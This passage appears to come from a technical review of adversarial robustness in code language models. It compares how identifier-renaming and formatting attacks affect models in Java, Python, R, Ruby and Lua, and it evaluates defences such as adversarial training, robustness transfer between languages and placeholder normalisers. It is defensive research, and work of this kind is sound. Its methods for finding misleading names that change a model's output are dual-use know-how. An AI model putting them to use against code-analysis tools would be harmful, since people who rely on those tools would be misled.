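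Training on other languages can also help models a lot with Ruby. Ahmed and Devanbu found that CodeBERT summarised Ruby better after fine-tuning on Python (14.09 BLEU) than on Ruby itself (12.53). They attribute this to the names that programs in the two languages share. Ruby and Python programs for the same task shared about three times as many name parts as programs for different tasks. An R script full of column names from one particular dataset may share much less with Python.

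Ruby may be a better stand-in for Julia or Lua than for R. In tests that did not measure robustness, *Cross-lingual Transfer in Programming Languages* found that Ruby was the best language to train on for clone detection in Julia and Lua, but JavaScript was best for code repair in both. Ruby's similarity to these languages therefore depends on the task.

Ruby results can therefore suggest what happens when a model knows a language but has few labelled examples of it, but they are weak evidence about languages missing from pre-training. Ruby would be a better substitute for those languages if researchers attacked models that were not trained on it. Chen, Fard and colleagues pre-trained and fine-tuned such models on the other CodeSearchNet languages, one at a time, and tested them on Ruby. Running the same attack on those models and on similar ones trained on Ruby would show how much prior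 exposure matters, with the language and test functions held constant.

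## Finding out why one language looks more robust than another

Suppose an attack on a model succeeds for 45% of the Java functions tested and 30% of the R functions. The difference could come from the model, the test functions or the attack. The table lists seven possible explanations and a result that would support each.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Less pre-training data | A model that saw as little Java as R is about equally robust in both |
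| Less fine-tuning data | The gap closes when both languages have the same number of labelled examples |
| Similarity to a well-covered language | Lua behaves like Python, and R does not, although R has more public code than Lua |
| Syntax and type system | Removing type declarations from the same programs changes the success rate |
| How the tokenizer splits names | Edits that change the split do more harm, and one language has more of them |
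| Low starting score | The gap closes for items the model handles equally well before the attack |
| Weaker attack | The gap closes when the attack has equally good replacements to try in both languages |

Several of these can be true at once and pull in opposite directions, so two equal scores don't show that none of them matters.

### Amount of training data

Too little pre-training data could make a model either more fragile or less. A model trained on little R may not have learned what R's constructs do, so it may rely more on names like `mean_age`, which look much the same in any language. A misleading name would then do more harm in R than in Java.

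On the other hand, the model may use so little of an R function that most edits don't change its output. A summariser that uses only the function's name, or defaults to a common description, produces the same summary after an attack renames every variable. R would then look more robust, even though the model captures its meaning less well.

Edits that should change the answer can distinguish these cases, as in the Verilog test by Rajabi and colleagues. For example, a tester could replace `mean` with `median` throughout a set of R functions. If the model's summaries stay the same as often as they do after a harmless renaming, much of the code has no effect on them.

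The evidence weakly suggests that models are more fragile in languages with little training data. RoBERTa had larger losses than CodeBERT in Java and Python, and the CodeGen version with extra Python training did better than the multilingual version. Liu and colleagues attribute the multilingual version's weakness partly to its "generalized tokenization", but the two versions share a tokenizer, so the extra training is a likelier cause. The evidence also fits a hypothesis from code search that abundant Python data gives models more consistent representations, but nobody has tested this by varying the amount of data.

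R's share of the training data may be even smaller than its repository count suggests. According to *Cross-lingual Transfer in Programming Languages*, most R code has a licence that inhibits its use in training.

The closest evidence on fine-tuning data is about accuracy on unedited code. Ahmed and Devanbu fine-tuned CodeBERT to summarise code in one language at a time, then in all six CodeSearchNet languages together. Wang, Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models, including CodeT5, in *One Adapter for All Programming Languages?* (2023). The table gives BLEU scores for training on one language and on all six.

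| Language | Labelled examples | CodeBERT | CodeT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruby | 24,927 | 12.53 → 14.75 | 15.18 → 15.23 |
| JavaScript | 58,025 | 13.86 → 15.80 | 16.09 → 15.61 |
| Java | 164,923 | 18.72 → 20.11 | 20.23 → 19.99 |
| Go | 167,288 | 18.15 → 18.77 | 19.70 → 19.66 |
| PHP | 241,241 | 25.48 → 26.23 | 25.88 → 25.78 |
| Python | 251,820 | 18.25 → 18.71 | 20.26 → 20.17 |

CodeBERT gained most in the languages with the fewest examples, improving by 18% in Ruby compared with 3% in Python. CodeT5 gained almost nothing in Ruby and lost a little in every other language. Wang and colleagues also trained adapters, which are small modules added inside CodeT5, while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. With only 200 examples per language, the adapters came close to the summarisation results from the full dataset.

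The R study used CodeT5, so having fewer labelled functions in R than in Java may have mattered little for accuracy. It could still have affected robustness, because models with similar BLEU scores can rely on different parts of the code. Neither team tested this by attacking its models.

### What code models share between languages

If a model represents the same idea in the same way in Python and Lua, it can use what it learned from Python to process Lua, but it may also make the same mistakes in both. The model could therefore carry over weaknesses as well as strengths from a well-covered language to a similar one.

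Names account for some of what languages share. Ahmed and Devanbu compared programs from Rosetta Code, a website with solutions to the same tasks in many languages. They split names into parts and measured the overlap between two programs as the number of shared parts divided by the number of parts in the program with fewer. Across 15 pairs of languages, the overlap averaged 0.31 for programs that solved the same task and 0.12 for unrelated programs of similar length. In one of their examples, functions in Java, PHP and JavaScript that search for one thing inside another all use the names `needle` and `haystack`. A model that learned these names from Java can use them in PHP, and an attack that renames them removes the same clue in both languages.

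In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), Kargaran, Liu and colleagues looked for structure that programming languages share inside the models. They gave CodeLlama and Llama 3.1 the same 581 code snippets in seven languages and measured how often a snippet's internal representation was closer to that of its own translation than to that of any other snippet. Just before the last layer, this happened about 90% of the time on average. C# matched the other languages best overall, and Python matched them less well. They also looked for neurons that respond mainly to one language, but had trouble isolating any for C# and Java.

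The translations usually kept the same variable names, so some of the agreement may come from those shared names. Renaming the variables in one language and measuring the agreement again would show how much.

*Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) also found that some neurons specialise in a single language while others matter for all of them, and that shared concepts sit mostly in the middle layers. But how much two languages share depends on the model. *What, Where, and How* (2026) compared seven pairs of equivalent constructs in Python and Rust, and found that a DeepSeek model shared 1.94 times as many neurons between them as a Qwen model did. The Qwen model shared only 3.8% for function definitions, which begin with `def` in Python and `fn` in Rust.

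The best evidence on R comes from *On the Impact of Language Selection* (2023), in which Katzy, Izadi and van Deursen trained CodeBERT-style models on 20 languages, one at a time. They compared the models' vectors for 2,718 tokens that occur in every language. C++, Python, Java, Go and JavaScript were close together, while R and Mathematica were among the most distant. The vectors for the same token were about as consistent within R as within most other languages. They were inconsistent in COBOL and WebAssembly, which Katzy and colleagues attribute to a lack of data. So R's distance probably isn't just a result of poor training.

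Some of these comparisons are doubtful because they use models trained from random starting weights. Two such models can represent the same information differently, which makes their vectors hard to compare. The models that all started from CodeBERT are easier to compare, and R was still distant from the other languages in that group. But CodeBERT was pretrained on Python and Java and not on R, which may have brought Python and Java closer together.

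These results suggest that a model can apply less of its Python knowledge to R than to a language like Lua, which would fit Lua's higher pass rates. They don't show that R is more fragile. The right measure of similarity also depends on the task. In *Cross-lingual Transfer in Programming Languages*, related languages gave similar results in code repair, but relatedness mattered less in the other tasks.

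### Syntax and type systems

A Java declaration such as `List<Patient> x` shows what `x` contains even after an attack renames the variable. R has no such declarations, so renaming a variable can remove more of the information about its contents. Renaming should therefore do more harm in R and Python than in Java. In code generation, strict syntax may instead make attacks more harmful, because a model under attack has more ways to write code that won't compile.

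*What, Where, and How* gives some indirect evidence that syntax affects robustness. It found that models represented constructs such as `for` and `if` more by their structure in Rust than in Python, and attributed this to Rust's stricter syntax, which makes the keywords less ambiguous. But it did not test whether this difference protects the models from misleading edits.

The attack results conflict. CodeAttack did more damage in Python than in Java, while ACCENT did more in Java. Rabbi and colleagues suggest that complex syntax makes C++ harder for models, but their two newest models were not more fragile in C++ overall.

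Syntax also can't explain a gap between two languages on its own if the gap changes with the model. In tests by Giagnorio and colleagues, o3-mini solved 84% of the McEval-Hard tasks in Haskell and 69% in Lua, while Qwen 3 solved 27% in Haskell and 55% in Lua. Haskell's strict type system was the same for both models, so it can't by itself explain why one did better in Haskell and the other in Lua. These scores are for unedited tasks, but a claim about syntax and robustness needs the same check across several models.

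TypeScript would allow a cleaner test, because it is essentially JavaScript with type declarations. A tester could attack the same TypeScript programs with and without the declarations, leaving the names and the logic unchanged. Python's optional type annotations would allow the same test.

### How the tokenizer splits names

Tokenizers split text according to how often character sequences occurred in their training data, so two similar names can produce very different tokens. In *TokDrift* (2025), Li, Deng and Nie give the example of `sortedLst`, which Llama 3 splits into `sorted`, `L` and `st`, while it splits `sorted_lst` into `sorted` and `_lst`. If names in one language split into less meaningful pieces, renaming may affect models differently in that language.

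Li and colleagues tested nine models on Java and Python programs after changing only the naming style or adding optional spaces. They measured sensitivity, the share of edited programs for which the model's output changed from correct to incorrect or the reverse. The table shows the results for naming-style changes in the largest model of each family.

| Model | Same pieces before and after | At least one name split differently |
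|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 (70B) | 8.13% | 11.21% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (32B) | 6.58% | 10.57% |
| DeepSeek-Coder (33B) | 6.61% | 10.82% |

Programs in the last column may also contain more or longer names, so the split may not account for the whole difference. Converting Java names to the underscore style changed the nine models' average accuracy only from 49.74% to 49.93%, as gains and losses largely cancelled out. An attack that searched for harmful splits could do more damage than this average suggests.

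It is less clear that tokenizers work worse on languages with little training data. In *From Where Words Come* (2026), Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov trained a tokenizer on code in 18 languages and measured how many bytes of new code each token covered. The table shows six of the languages.

| Language | Size in the data collection (GB) | Bytes per token |
|---|---|---|
| Java | 11.15 | 3.88 |
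| C# | 5.70 | 4.27 |
| Go | 2.81 | 3.03 |
| Swift | 0.76 | 4.14 |
| Lua | 0.33 | 3.26 |
| Julia | 0.16 | 3.04 |

Go had almost 18 times as much data as Julia but did no better, and Swift did better than Java. Across all 18 languages, the rank correlation between the two columns is only about 0.3, as calculated from the paper's figures. Bytes per token also depends on how people write a language, since long common words take few tokens. In *Tokka-Bench* (2026), Gubler warns that such measures are most reliable for comparing tokenizers within one language.

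Gubler also found that three recent tokenizers were almost equally efficient on eight programming languages, while GPT-2's was 29% to 51% less efficient. CodeBERT inherited GPT-2's vocabulary through RoBERTa, so tokenization may matter more in the older attack studies than in tests of current models. However, *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) describes mixed results on whether tokens per word, a measure of efficiency, predicts a model's performance in a natural language.

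Under-trained tokens, which are in a model's vocabulary but rarely or never appeared in its training data, pose a more specific risk. Chizhov and colleagues examined the 2% of StarCoder2's tokens that looked most like known under-trained ones, and found that 44% were full or partial names of variables or functions, compared with 0.1% for Qwen2.5-Coder. A renaming attack could introduce such a token by accident, so a tester should record which tokens each new name contains and how many.

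### Starting scores and attack strength

A low score before the attack can make a language look more or less robust than it is (see the section on scoring). If this explains the gap in robustness between two languages, the gap should shrink when the tester compares items that had similar scores before the attack.

An attack can also be weaker in one language even when its rules are the same. In tests by Li and colleagues, adding a space between a full stop and the name after it lowered the nine models' average accuracy by 1.15 points in Java and 0.62 in Python. On GitHub, the version with a space is 16% as common as the version without it in Java, and 38% as common in Python. The edit may do more harm in Java because the spacing is rarer there. But this pattern doesn't hold for every edit. Adding a space inside empty brackets did more harm in Java even though that spacing is rarer in Python.

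When a renaming attack is stronger in one language than in another, the most likely cause is that the model generating candidate names was not trained on one of the languages, as with the CodeBERT model that Zhao and colleagues used for R.

### Experiments that separate the causes

**Testers can use the same programs in every language.** Careful translation can preserve both the tasks and the names. The snippets that Kargaran and colleagues used would suit a test of summarisation in seven languages, although someone would have to translate them into R. Translated R may look like Java in R syntax, so the tester should also attack native R code. If models look robust only on native R code, its style or subject matter is a more likely cause than R's basic syntax.

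**A tester can train victim models on different amounts of data.** *Cross-lingual Transfer in Programming Languages* tried training sets of 10,000 to 100,000 examples to decide how much data to use, repeating some examples in languages that had too few. Wang and colleagues used as few as 100 examples. To test robustness, a tester could fine-tune CodeT5 on 1,000, 3,000, 10,000 and 30,000 functions in both Java and R, then attack each model. If the two languages are equally robust at each size, a difference in labelled data could explain the original gap. If a gap remains at every size, it needs another explanation. No function should be repeated within a training set, since repeated examples add little new information.

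Pre-training needs a similar test, and the most informative version would make Java artificially scarce. Researchers would train one small model on plenty of Java and little R, and another on equally small amounts of both, keeping the rest of the data as similar as possible. If the second model is as fragile in Java as in R, and the first is much less fragile in Java, the amount of data is probably the cause. Chizhov and colleagues trained models with 100 million parameters on two graphics processors, so this experiment would not necessarily need a large laboratory. Its results might not apply to much larger models.

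The tester can match Java and R items on their starting score by running each unedited item ten times and pairing items with similar success rates. Some items will have looked easy by luck, so the tester should measure the score before the attack on a fresh set of runs. Matching may also leave only easy R problems, in which case the result applies only to those.

**Fit a regression across many languages.** *Cross-lingual Transfer in Programming Languages* offers a list of features to start from. To predict which language is best to train on for a given target, it used properties such as static typing, the overlap in names and keywords, problem difficulty, and whether the model had seen each language in pre-training. A tester could use similar features to predict whether an attack succeeds. If p is the probability of success on one item, a simple model is

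log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁D + b₂S + b₃T + b₄K + b₅A + b₆C + u + v

where D is the logarithm of the amount of pre-training data in the language, S is the language's similarity to Python, and T is 1 if it has static types and 0 otherwise. K is the number of tokens per name, A is the item's success rate before the attack, and C is the number of usable candidates per name. The term u covers other differences between languages, and v covers differences between problems.

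The number of languages limits such a model more than the number of programs does. D, S and T have only one value per language, so the tester learns almost nothing more about their effects from thousands of extra R functions. The 24 languages in MultiPL-E might be enough to estimate two or three such effects, but popular languages tend to resemble one another, which makes the effects of D and S hard to separate. K, A and C vary within each language, so adding programs does help to estimate their effects.

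The tester should also fit the model without A. Pre-training data can affect robustness by raising the starting score, and including A would hide that part of its effect. The 18-feature analysis by Rabbi and colleagues can't replace this regression, because they analyzed failures within each language separately.

### An advantage for R that disappears

In a hypothetical test of the candidate generator, a team fine-tunes CodeT5 on the same number of functions in Java and R. It then selects 400 programs that exist in both languages and that the model summarises correctly in both. The attack renames local variables, checks that each edit is valid, and has the same query limit in both languages.

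The team runs the attack with the published CodeBERT as the generator, then trains CodeBERT further on equal amounts of new Java and R code and runs the attack again.

| Candidate generator | Usable candidates per name (Java) | Usable candidates per name (R) | Attack success rate (Java) | Attack success rate (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published CodeBERT | 30 | 12 | 45% | 30% |
| CodeBERT trained further on Java and R | 31 | 29 | 46% | 44% |

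R's advantage falls from 15 points to 2. With 400 programs per language, the margin of error on each difference is about 7 points, so the second run shows no clear difference.

Both runs used the same victim model, training data, tokenizer and test programs, and the starting scores were the same. If any of these had been enough to make the model 15 points more robust in R, the advantage should have remained when the generator changed. The first result therefore can't be explained solely by the amount of pre-training or fine-tuning data, R's similarity to other languages, its syntax, the victim's tokenizer or a low starting score. The generator's tokenizer isn't the cause either, because further training left its vocabulary unchanged. The best explanation is that the published generator wasn't trained on R.

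Some of the other factors may still matter if their effects cancel out. For example, scarce pre-training data could make the model more fragile in R while something else makes it more robust. The retrained generator might also suit R better than Java, which could hide greater robustness in R. To check this, the team could run an attack that needs no generator, such as one that takes names from other functions in the same language.

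If R's success rate had risen only to 36%, the weak generator would have accounted for about 6 of the 15 points. The team would then have needed the experiments with graded training data to look for the cause of the rest.

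## Testing whether defences learned in one language protect another

Hardening is training meant to make a model more robust. A team that wants to harden a model for R could train it to resist attacks on Java code, because Java has far more labelled functions than R and already has tools that edit its code safely. If the robustness carries over to R, the team needs an R attack only for testing.

### How adversarial training works

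Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights θ to reduce the loss J on programs as people wrote them. Adversarial training reduces the loss on the most harmful edited version of each program:

minimise over θ: the average of max over q in Q of J(θ, q(x), y)

Here x is a program, y is the correct answer, Q is the set of allowed edits, and q(x) is the program after edit q. The inner step keeps the weights fixed and searches Q for the edit that raises the loss most. The outer step then changes the weights to lower the loss on that edited program. Training repeats both steps, so each new edit targets the model's current weaknesses.

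The inner search takes a lot of computation because renaming the n arguments of a function with a vocabulary of V words allows roughly Vⁿ combinations. In *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020) made the search practical by doing part of it before training. They applied eight kinds of edit to every program, such as renaming a parameter or adding a statement that never runs, and left a hole where the new name or string would go. During training, they used a gradient to choose the token that would raise the loss most. They allowed only one edit per program.

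The task was to predict a function's name from its body. The table gives F1 scores before and under attack for two networks that predate today's models. Seq2seq reads code as a sequence of tokens, and code2seq reads paths through the syntax tree.

| Dataset | Seq2seq, normal training | Seq2seq, adversarial training | Code2seq, normal training | Code2seq, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
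| Java-small | 37.8 → 23.3 | 40.7 → 32.0 | 41.4 → 24.6 | 43.6 → 31.6 |
| CodeSearchNet Java | 32.3 → 17.2 | 37.8 → 32.8 | 39.2 → 19.6 | 40.6 → 27.5 |
| CodeSearchNet Python | 28.9 → 16.2 | 36.2 → 32.2 | 37.4 → 21.0 | 37.3 → 23.8 |
| Py150 (Python) | 34.3 → 22.0 | 41.8 → 37.1 | 39.7 → 23.7 | 40.2 → 29.5 |

Adversarial training helped in both languages, but which language gained more depended on the network. It raised code2seq's score under attack by 7 to 8 points in Java and 3 to 6 in Python, and seq2seq's by 9 to 16 in Java and 15 to 16 in Python. On the first Java set, seq2seq lost 14.5 points under attack after normal training and 8.7 after adversarial training.

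Seq2seq achieved much of its gain without the gradient search. When Ramakrishnan and colleagues filled the holes at random during training, seq2seq scored 30.1 under attack on CodeSearchNet Java and 29.8 on CodeSearchNet Python, only 2 to 3 points lower than with the search. By contrast, *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024), a literature review, describes a comparison in which adversarial examples, not merely perturbed ones, were the key factor. A test of robustness transfer should therefore use the same method to choose training edits in every language.

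Protection can extend beyond the attack used in training. On CodeSearchNet Java, an attack with five edits lowered the normally trained seq2seq to 9.8, but the version trained against single edits still scored 29.7. The table doesn't show whether protection also extends to another language, because each model was trained and attacked in the same language.

### Gains measured separately for each language

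*CLAWSAT* (2022) starts training for robustness during pre-training. Its method, ClawSAT, trains a model to give similar representations to a program, a randomly edited copy and an adversarially edited copy. Fine-tuning then combines ordinary training with occasional rounds on adversarial examples. The paper compares ClawSAT with ContraCode, an earlier method that pre-trains without adversarial copies.

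In summarisation, ClawSAT raised the F1 score under attack from 28.97 to 40.70 in Python and from 33.01 to 38.80 in Java. Robustness improved almost equally in the two languages, as the loss caused by the attack shrank by 5.9 points in Python and 5.4 in Java. Python's total gain was twice as large because its score on unedited code also rose by 5.8 points, compared with 0.4 in Java. Each model was pre-trained, fine-tuned and attacked in one language only.

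SPACE, the defence that Li and colleagues tested on CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, slightly changes the vectors that encode identifiers. It uses the gradient to find the change that raises the loss most within a size limit, applies the same change to every occurrence of a name, and leaves keywords as they are. The changed vectors need not match any real name, so SPACE doesn't have to search for real names or check that an edited program is valid. That would help in R, where valid renaming is hard, but the team would still need labelled R functions.

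Li and colleagues tested code search in six languages after applying a fixed set of edits that don't change what the code does. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank on the edited code, out of 100.

| Language | CodeBERT | CodeBERT with SPACE | GraphCodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT with SPACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruby | 62.6 | 67.1 | 63.2 | 69.8 |
| JavaScript | 54.8 | 59.5 | 57.2 | 62.9 |
| Go | 84.1 | 88.5 | 84.5 | 89.2 |
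| Python | 61.1 | 65.8 | 62.5 | 67.8 |
| Java | 62.1 | 66.5 | 62.6 | 68.1 |
| PHP | 58.2 | 62.3 | 58.2 | 64.1 |

SPACE helped in every language tested. Ruby has about a tenth of Python's labelled examples, yet it gained about as much as Python with CodeBERT and slightly more with GraphCodeBERT. Hardening a model directly on a language with few labelled examples may therefore be worthwhile, at least when its pre-training data included that language.

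The edits in this test did not target a particular model. Li and colleagues used only one task, defect detection in C, to test attacks that search for harmful names. On that task, SPACE lowered the success rate of one such attack, ALERT, against GraphCodeBERT from 77% to 66%. They report no test in which a model was hardened in one language and attacked in another.

### Measuring how much protection carries over

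To test robustness transfer from Java to R, a tester needs three versions of the same model: one with no hardening, one hardened on Java and one hardened on R. The tester attacks all three in R and calculates

share carried over = (A_source − A_none) / (A_target − A_none)

where A_none, A_source and A_target are the accuracies under attack in R of the unhardened, Java-hardened and R-hardened models. Suppose they are 30%, 38% and 46%. Java hardening gains 8 points and R hardening gains 16, so the share carried over is 8/16, or one half.

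A share of zero means Java hardening gave no protection in R, and a negative share means it did harm. The share can exceed 1 if Java hardening works better than R hardening, perhaps because it uses more examples. If R hardening barely helps, the denominator is close to zero and the share means little, so the tester should always report the three accuracies too.

The share is also hard to measure precisely. With 400 R programs, the margin of error in this example is about 0.36 either way, so the true share could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.86. With 4,000 programs, the margin would be about 0.11. Both margins treat the three accuracies as independent. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show how much further the result varies.

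The three models should differ only in their hardening. All need the same unedited R examples to learn the task. The unhardened model should also get as much extra training on unedited Java as the Java-hardened model gets on edited Java, because otherwise the extra training could explain the gain. Hardening with equal numbers of Java and R examples would show how much the language matters. A second comparison using all available Java examples would show whether plentiful Java data can make up for scarce R data.

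As with the retrained code search model, each version needs a new attack made for it. The Java-hardened model also needs an attack in Java, because if hardening failed there, a share of zero in R would not show whether the defence can transfer.

Transfer may depend on direction, so the experiment should also test transfer from R to Java. *TypeProbe* (2026) trained small classifiers to read variable types from a model's internal states. In one task with CodeLlama, a classifier trained on Python code without type annotations scored 45 on Java, but one trained on Java scored only 4 on that kind of Python code.

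### Models hardened without C or C++

In *ContraBERT*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran a cross-language test, apparently without planning to. They trained CodeBERT further on the six CodeSearchNet languages to give similar representations to a function and an edited copy of it. They then measured robustness only on POJ-104, a collection of programs in C and C++, neither of which is in CodeSearchNet.

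Liu and colleagues tested how well models could match programs that solve the same problem, without fine-tuning. They took the programs that each model matched correctly and randomly renamed up to eight variables in each. The hardened model, ContraBERT, was still right on 64.9% of its programs, compared with about 40% for CodeBERT. When they left variable renaming out of ContraBERT's hardening, its figure fell to 29.1%. The protection therefore depended on training against the same kind of edit, and a tester should not expect hardening against one kind of edit to protect against another in a new language.

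In *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations*, He, Xu and colleagues (2026) hardened four encoders on Java and Python, deliberately leaving out C and C++. Their six edits were random renaming, turning `while` loops into `for` loops and the reverse, two ways of rewriting increments such as `x++`, and negating an `if` statement's condition and swapping its branches. They fine-tuned the models on unedited programs from each test set, then applied the edits in combination to the test programs.

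The table shows results for finding programs that solve the same problem. The score, out of 100, is highest when all the matching programs rank first. Each arrow goes from the score on edited programs without hardening to the score with it. The percentages, calculated from the paper's scores, show how much of the loss caused by the edits was recovered by hardening.

| Test set | CodeBERT | Loss recovered | GraphCodeBERT | Loss recovered |
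|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java250 | 51.16 → 59.27 | 31% | 53.52 → 62.30 | 31% |
| Python800 | 62.17 → 70.55 | 39% | 65.89 → 73.91 | 40% |
| C++1400 | 25.59 → 31.43 | 19% | 30.26 → 33.68 | 12% |
| POJ-104 (C and C++) | 55.96 → 62.03 | 21% | 58.63 → 67.32 | 34% |

Hardening on Java and Python also helped on the C++ dataset C++1400, though less than it did in Java or Python. This is fairly direct evidence that some robustness can transfer. It may also be more relevant to R than one might expect from C++'s popularity. He and colleagues write that the original encoders had seen C and C++ in pre-training, but CodeSearchNet, the dataset used to pre-train CodeBERT, contains neither, so C++ was probably as new to CodeBERT as R would be.

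The test has no model hardened on C++, so it can't show what share of the gain carried over. If C++ hardening had gained as much on C++1400 as the actual hardening did on Java250, the share would be between 39% and 72% for the four encoders, but there is no evidence that it would have. The test also lacks a control model given the same extra training on unedited Java and Python. Part of the gain could come from the extra training alone, since CodeBERT's score on unedited C++1400 programs rose by 1.6 points. Each result comes from a single run, and the edits were not chosen to do the most harm.

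He et al. suggest that the protection carried over because their edits target structures common to Java, Python and C++, and because the three languages share keywords, operators and brackets. R has less in common with them. It has no `++` or `+=`, and its `for` loop steps through the elements of a vector, so only renaming and the `if` edit have direct equivalents in R.

They also retested ContraBERT on edited programs. It beat CodeBERT by 6.8 points on POJ-104 but by only 1.5 on C++1400, and it scored 1.5 points below CodeBERT in Java, one of the languages it was hardened on. ContraBERT's hardening had not included the loop and `if` edits, which may partly explain these results. Testing only on POJ-104 would have suggested that its protection carried over well to C++.

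Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, had less encouraging results. They fine-tuned six code-generation models on prompts with typing errors, synonyms and reworded sentences. In Python, this usually reduced the robust drop by about 4% to 6% but lowered pass@1 by 1% to 3%. In preliminary tests on Java and C++, the models' performance fell notably. The models may be worse at coding in those languages rather than more sensitive to edits. But the edits changed English descriptions, which look much the same whatever language the code is in, so one might have expected this kind of protection to carry over easily.

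No one appears to have published a test of robustness transfer with R, Julia, Lua or Racket as the target.

### Better accuracy in a new language is not robustness

Robust training can improve a model's performance in human languages it was not fine-tuned on. In *Improving Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer Learning via Robust Training*, Huang, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a multilingual model on English and tested it in other languages. An English sentence and its French translation have similar but not identical vectors inside the model. Huang and colleagues reasoned that this difference acts like an adversarial perturbation, so a model trained to ignore small changes in the vectors should also handle the French sentence.

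The best methods, which used either synonyms or random changes to the vectors, raised average accuracy from 83.4% to 85.5% at recognising paraphrases and from 66.0% to 67.6% at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on paraphrases improved most in Korean and Japanese, by about 4 points. Adversarial training, the method closest to the defences for code, reached only 84.0% on paraphrases and did not improve average accuracy on the other task.

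These scores are for unattacked sentences in the new languages. A model's accuracy in Korean could rise from 74% to 78% while an attack still succeeded on half of the sentences it got right. The multilingual model was also pre-trained on text in all these languages, but some code models have had no R in their training data.

The evidence on coding skill has the same limitation and is less consistent. *Parallel-SFT* (2026), which tries to transfer skills from one programming language to others, describes earlier attempts as having mixed results. In one, giving models help from another programming language often worked worse than just asking for the code. Even a model that has learned to write correct Lua from Python examples can still be misled by a renamed variable.

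Some tasks are closer to robustness testing because they require a model to judge whether two programs behave the same. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) trained models to recognise small changes that leave a program's behaviour intact. Most did better after training on Java and C together than on either alone. However, both test languages were in the training data, and the study did not test the models against attacks.

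In *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025), models fine-tuned to compare pairs of Python programs also improved at comparing Python programs with Java or C++ programs. Only the Python program was edited, so the test shows that protection against Python edits still holds when the other program is in a new language, but not whether the models are protected against edits to Java or C++.

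### Replacing names with placeholders

Some defences need no training data in the target language. Docstring repair is one, but it corrects only the English text. For renamed variables, a program called a normaliser can replace names with standard placeholders before the model reads the code. The `keep_high` function from the earlier R example would become:

```r
func0 <- function(var0, var1) {
  dplyr::filter(var0, score > var1)
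}
```

If an attacker renames `cutoff` to `threshold`, the normaliser still produces this text. The model receives the same input as before the attack, so the edit can't change its answer, apart from random variation between runs. This protection doesn't depend on how much R the model was trained on.

The normaliser protects only against changes to the names it replaces. Here it leaves the column name `score` unchanged, so an attacker who controls the whole script could rename the column in both the data and the code. Inserting an unused variable could also shift the numbering, turning `var1` into `var2`. Replacing column names as well would prevent the first attack. The normalised copy doesn't have to run, since it is used only as input to the model, but the model would lose useful information about the data.

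Each language needs its own normaliser, and mistakes are easy to make. *Style, Not Self* (2026), a study of whether models can recognise who wrote a piece of code, built one for Python that left imported names, built-in functions, attributes and the top-level names called by the tests unchanged. An early version failed to rename the parameters of anonymous functions and the names of nested functions, which in a defence would remain open to attack. A later version broke imports inside function bodies. An R normaliser would also have to handle the shortened argument names and backticks described earlier.

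The main drawback is lower accuracy, which depends on the task. In the tests by Shen and colleagues described earlier, placeholders hurt code search and summarisation but not completion. Training on placeholders would let a model adapt to them but could not restore the lost information. Ahmed and Devanbu's summariser still did much worse after such training, though it used a single placeholder for all names, which removes more information than numbered placeholders do. *CLARC* found that hiding names hurt code search especially for functions that use custom types, so a normaliser might do less harm if it kept type names, though this would leave those names open to attack.

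In *Robustness of AI Models in Software Vulnerability Detection*, which covers C and C++, Gonçalves (2025) reports that placeholders made a model more resistant to renaming but lowered its overall accuracy. Adversarial fine-tuning raised the same model's F1 score on edited code from 59% to 65%, close to its 66% on unedited code. However, this fine-tuning required edited training examples in the target language.

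The model should be given code in the same standard form in training and in use. In *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025), removing line breaks only from the test code lowered one model's performance by about 6.9%. A tester should also report accuracy on normalised code, not just the attack success rate. *Is Your Benchmark Still Useful?* (2025) makes benchmarks harder by replacing variable names in the same way as a defence against renaming, so the defence can itself lower accuracy somewhat, as an attack would.

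A large model could instead give each variable a new descriptive name, which might preserve more accuracy, but it may keep the attacker's names. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 kept wrong but plausible names when it reconstructed deliberately obscured code. Replacing the existing names with placeholders first would remove the misleading ones, though the new names could still be wrong.

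Whether placeholders are worth the loss of accuracy on ordinary code depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose a detector is right on 80% of ordinary R functions and 50% of attacked ones without placeholders, and on 70% of both with them. If a share p of the functions contains an attack, accuracy without placeholders is 80 − 30p per cent, which is below 70% only when p is more than one third. Someone summarising a colleague's scripts will rarely meet that many attacks. A maintainer screening contributions from strangers might still accept the lower average accuracy, because a single missed flaw can do serious damage.
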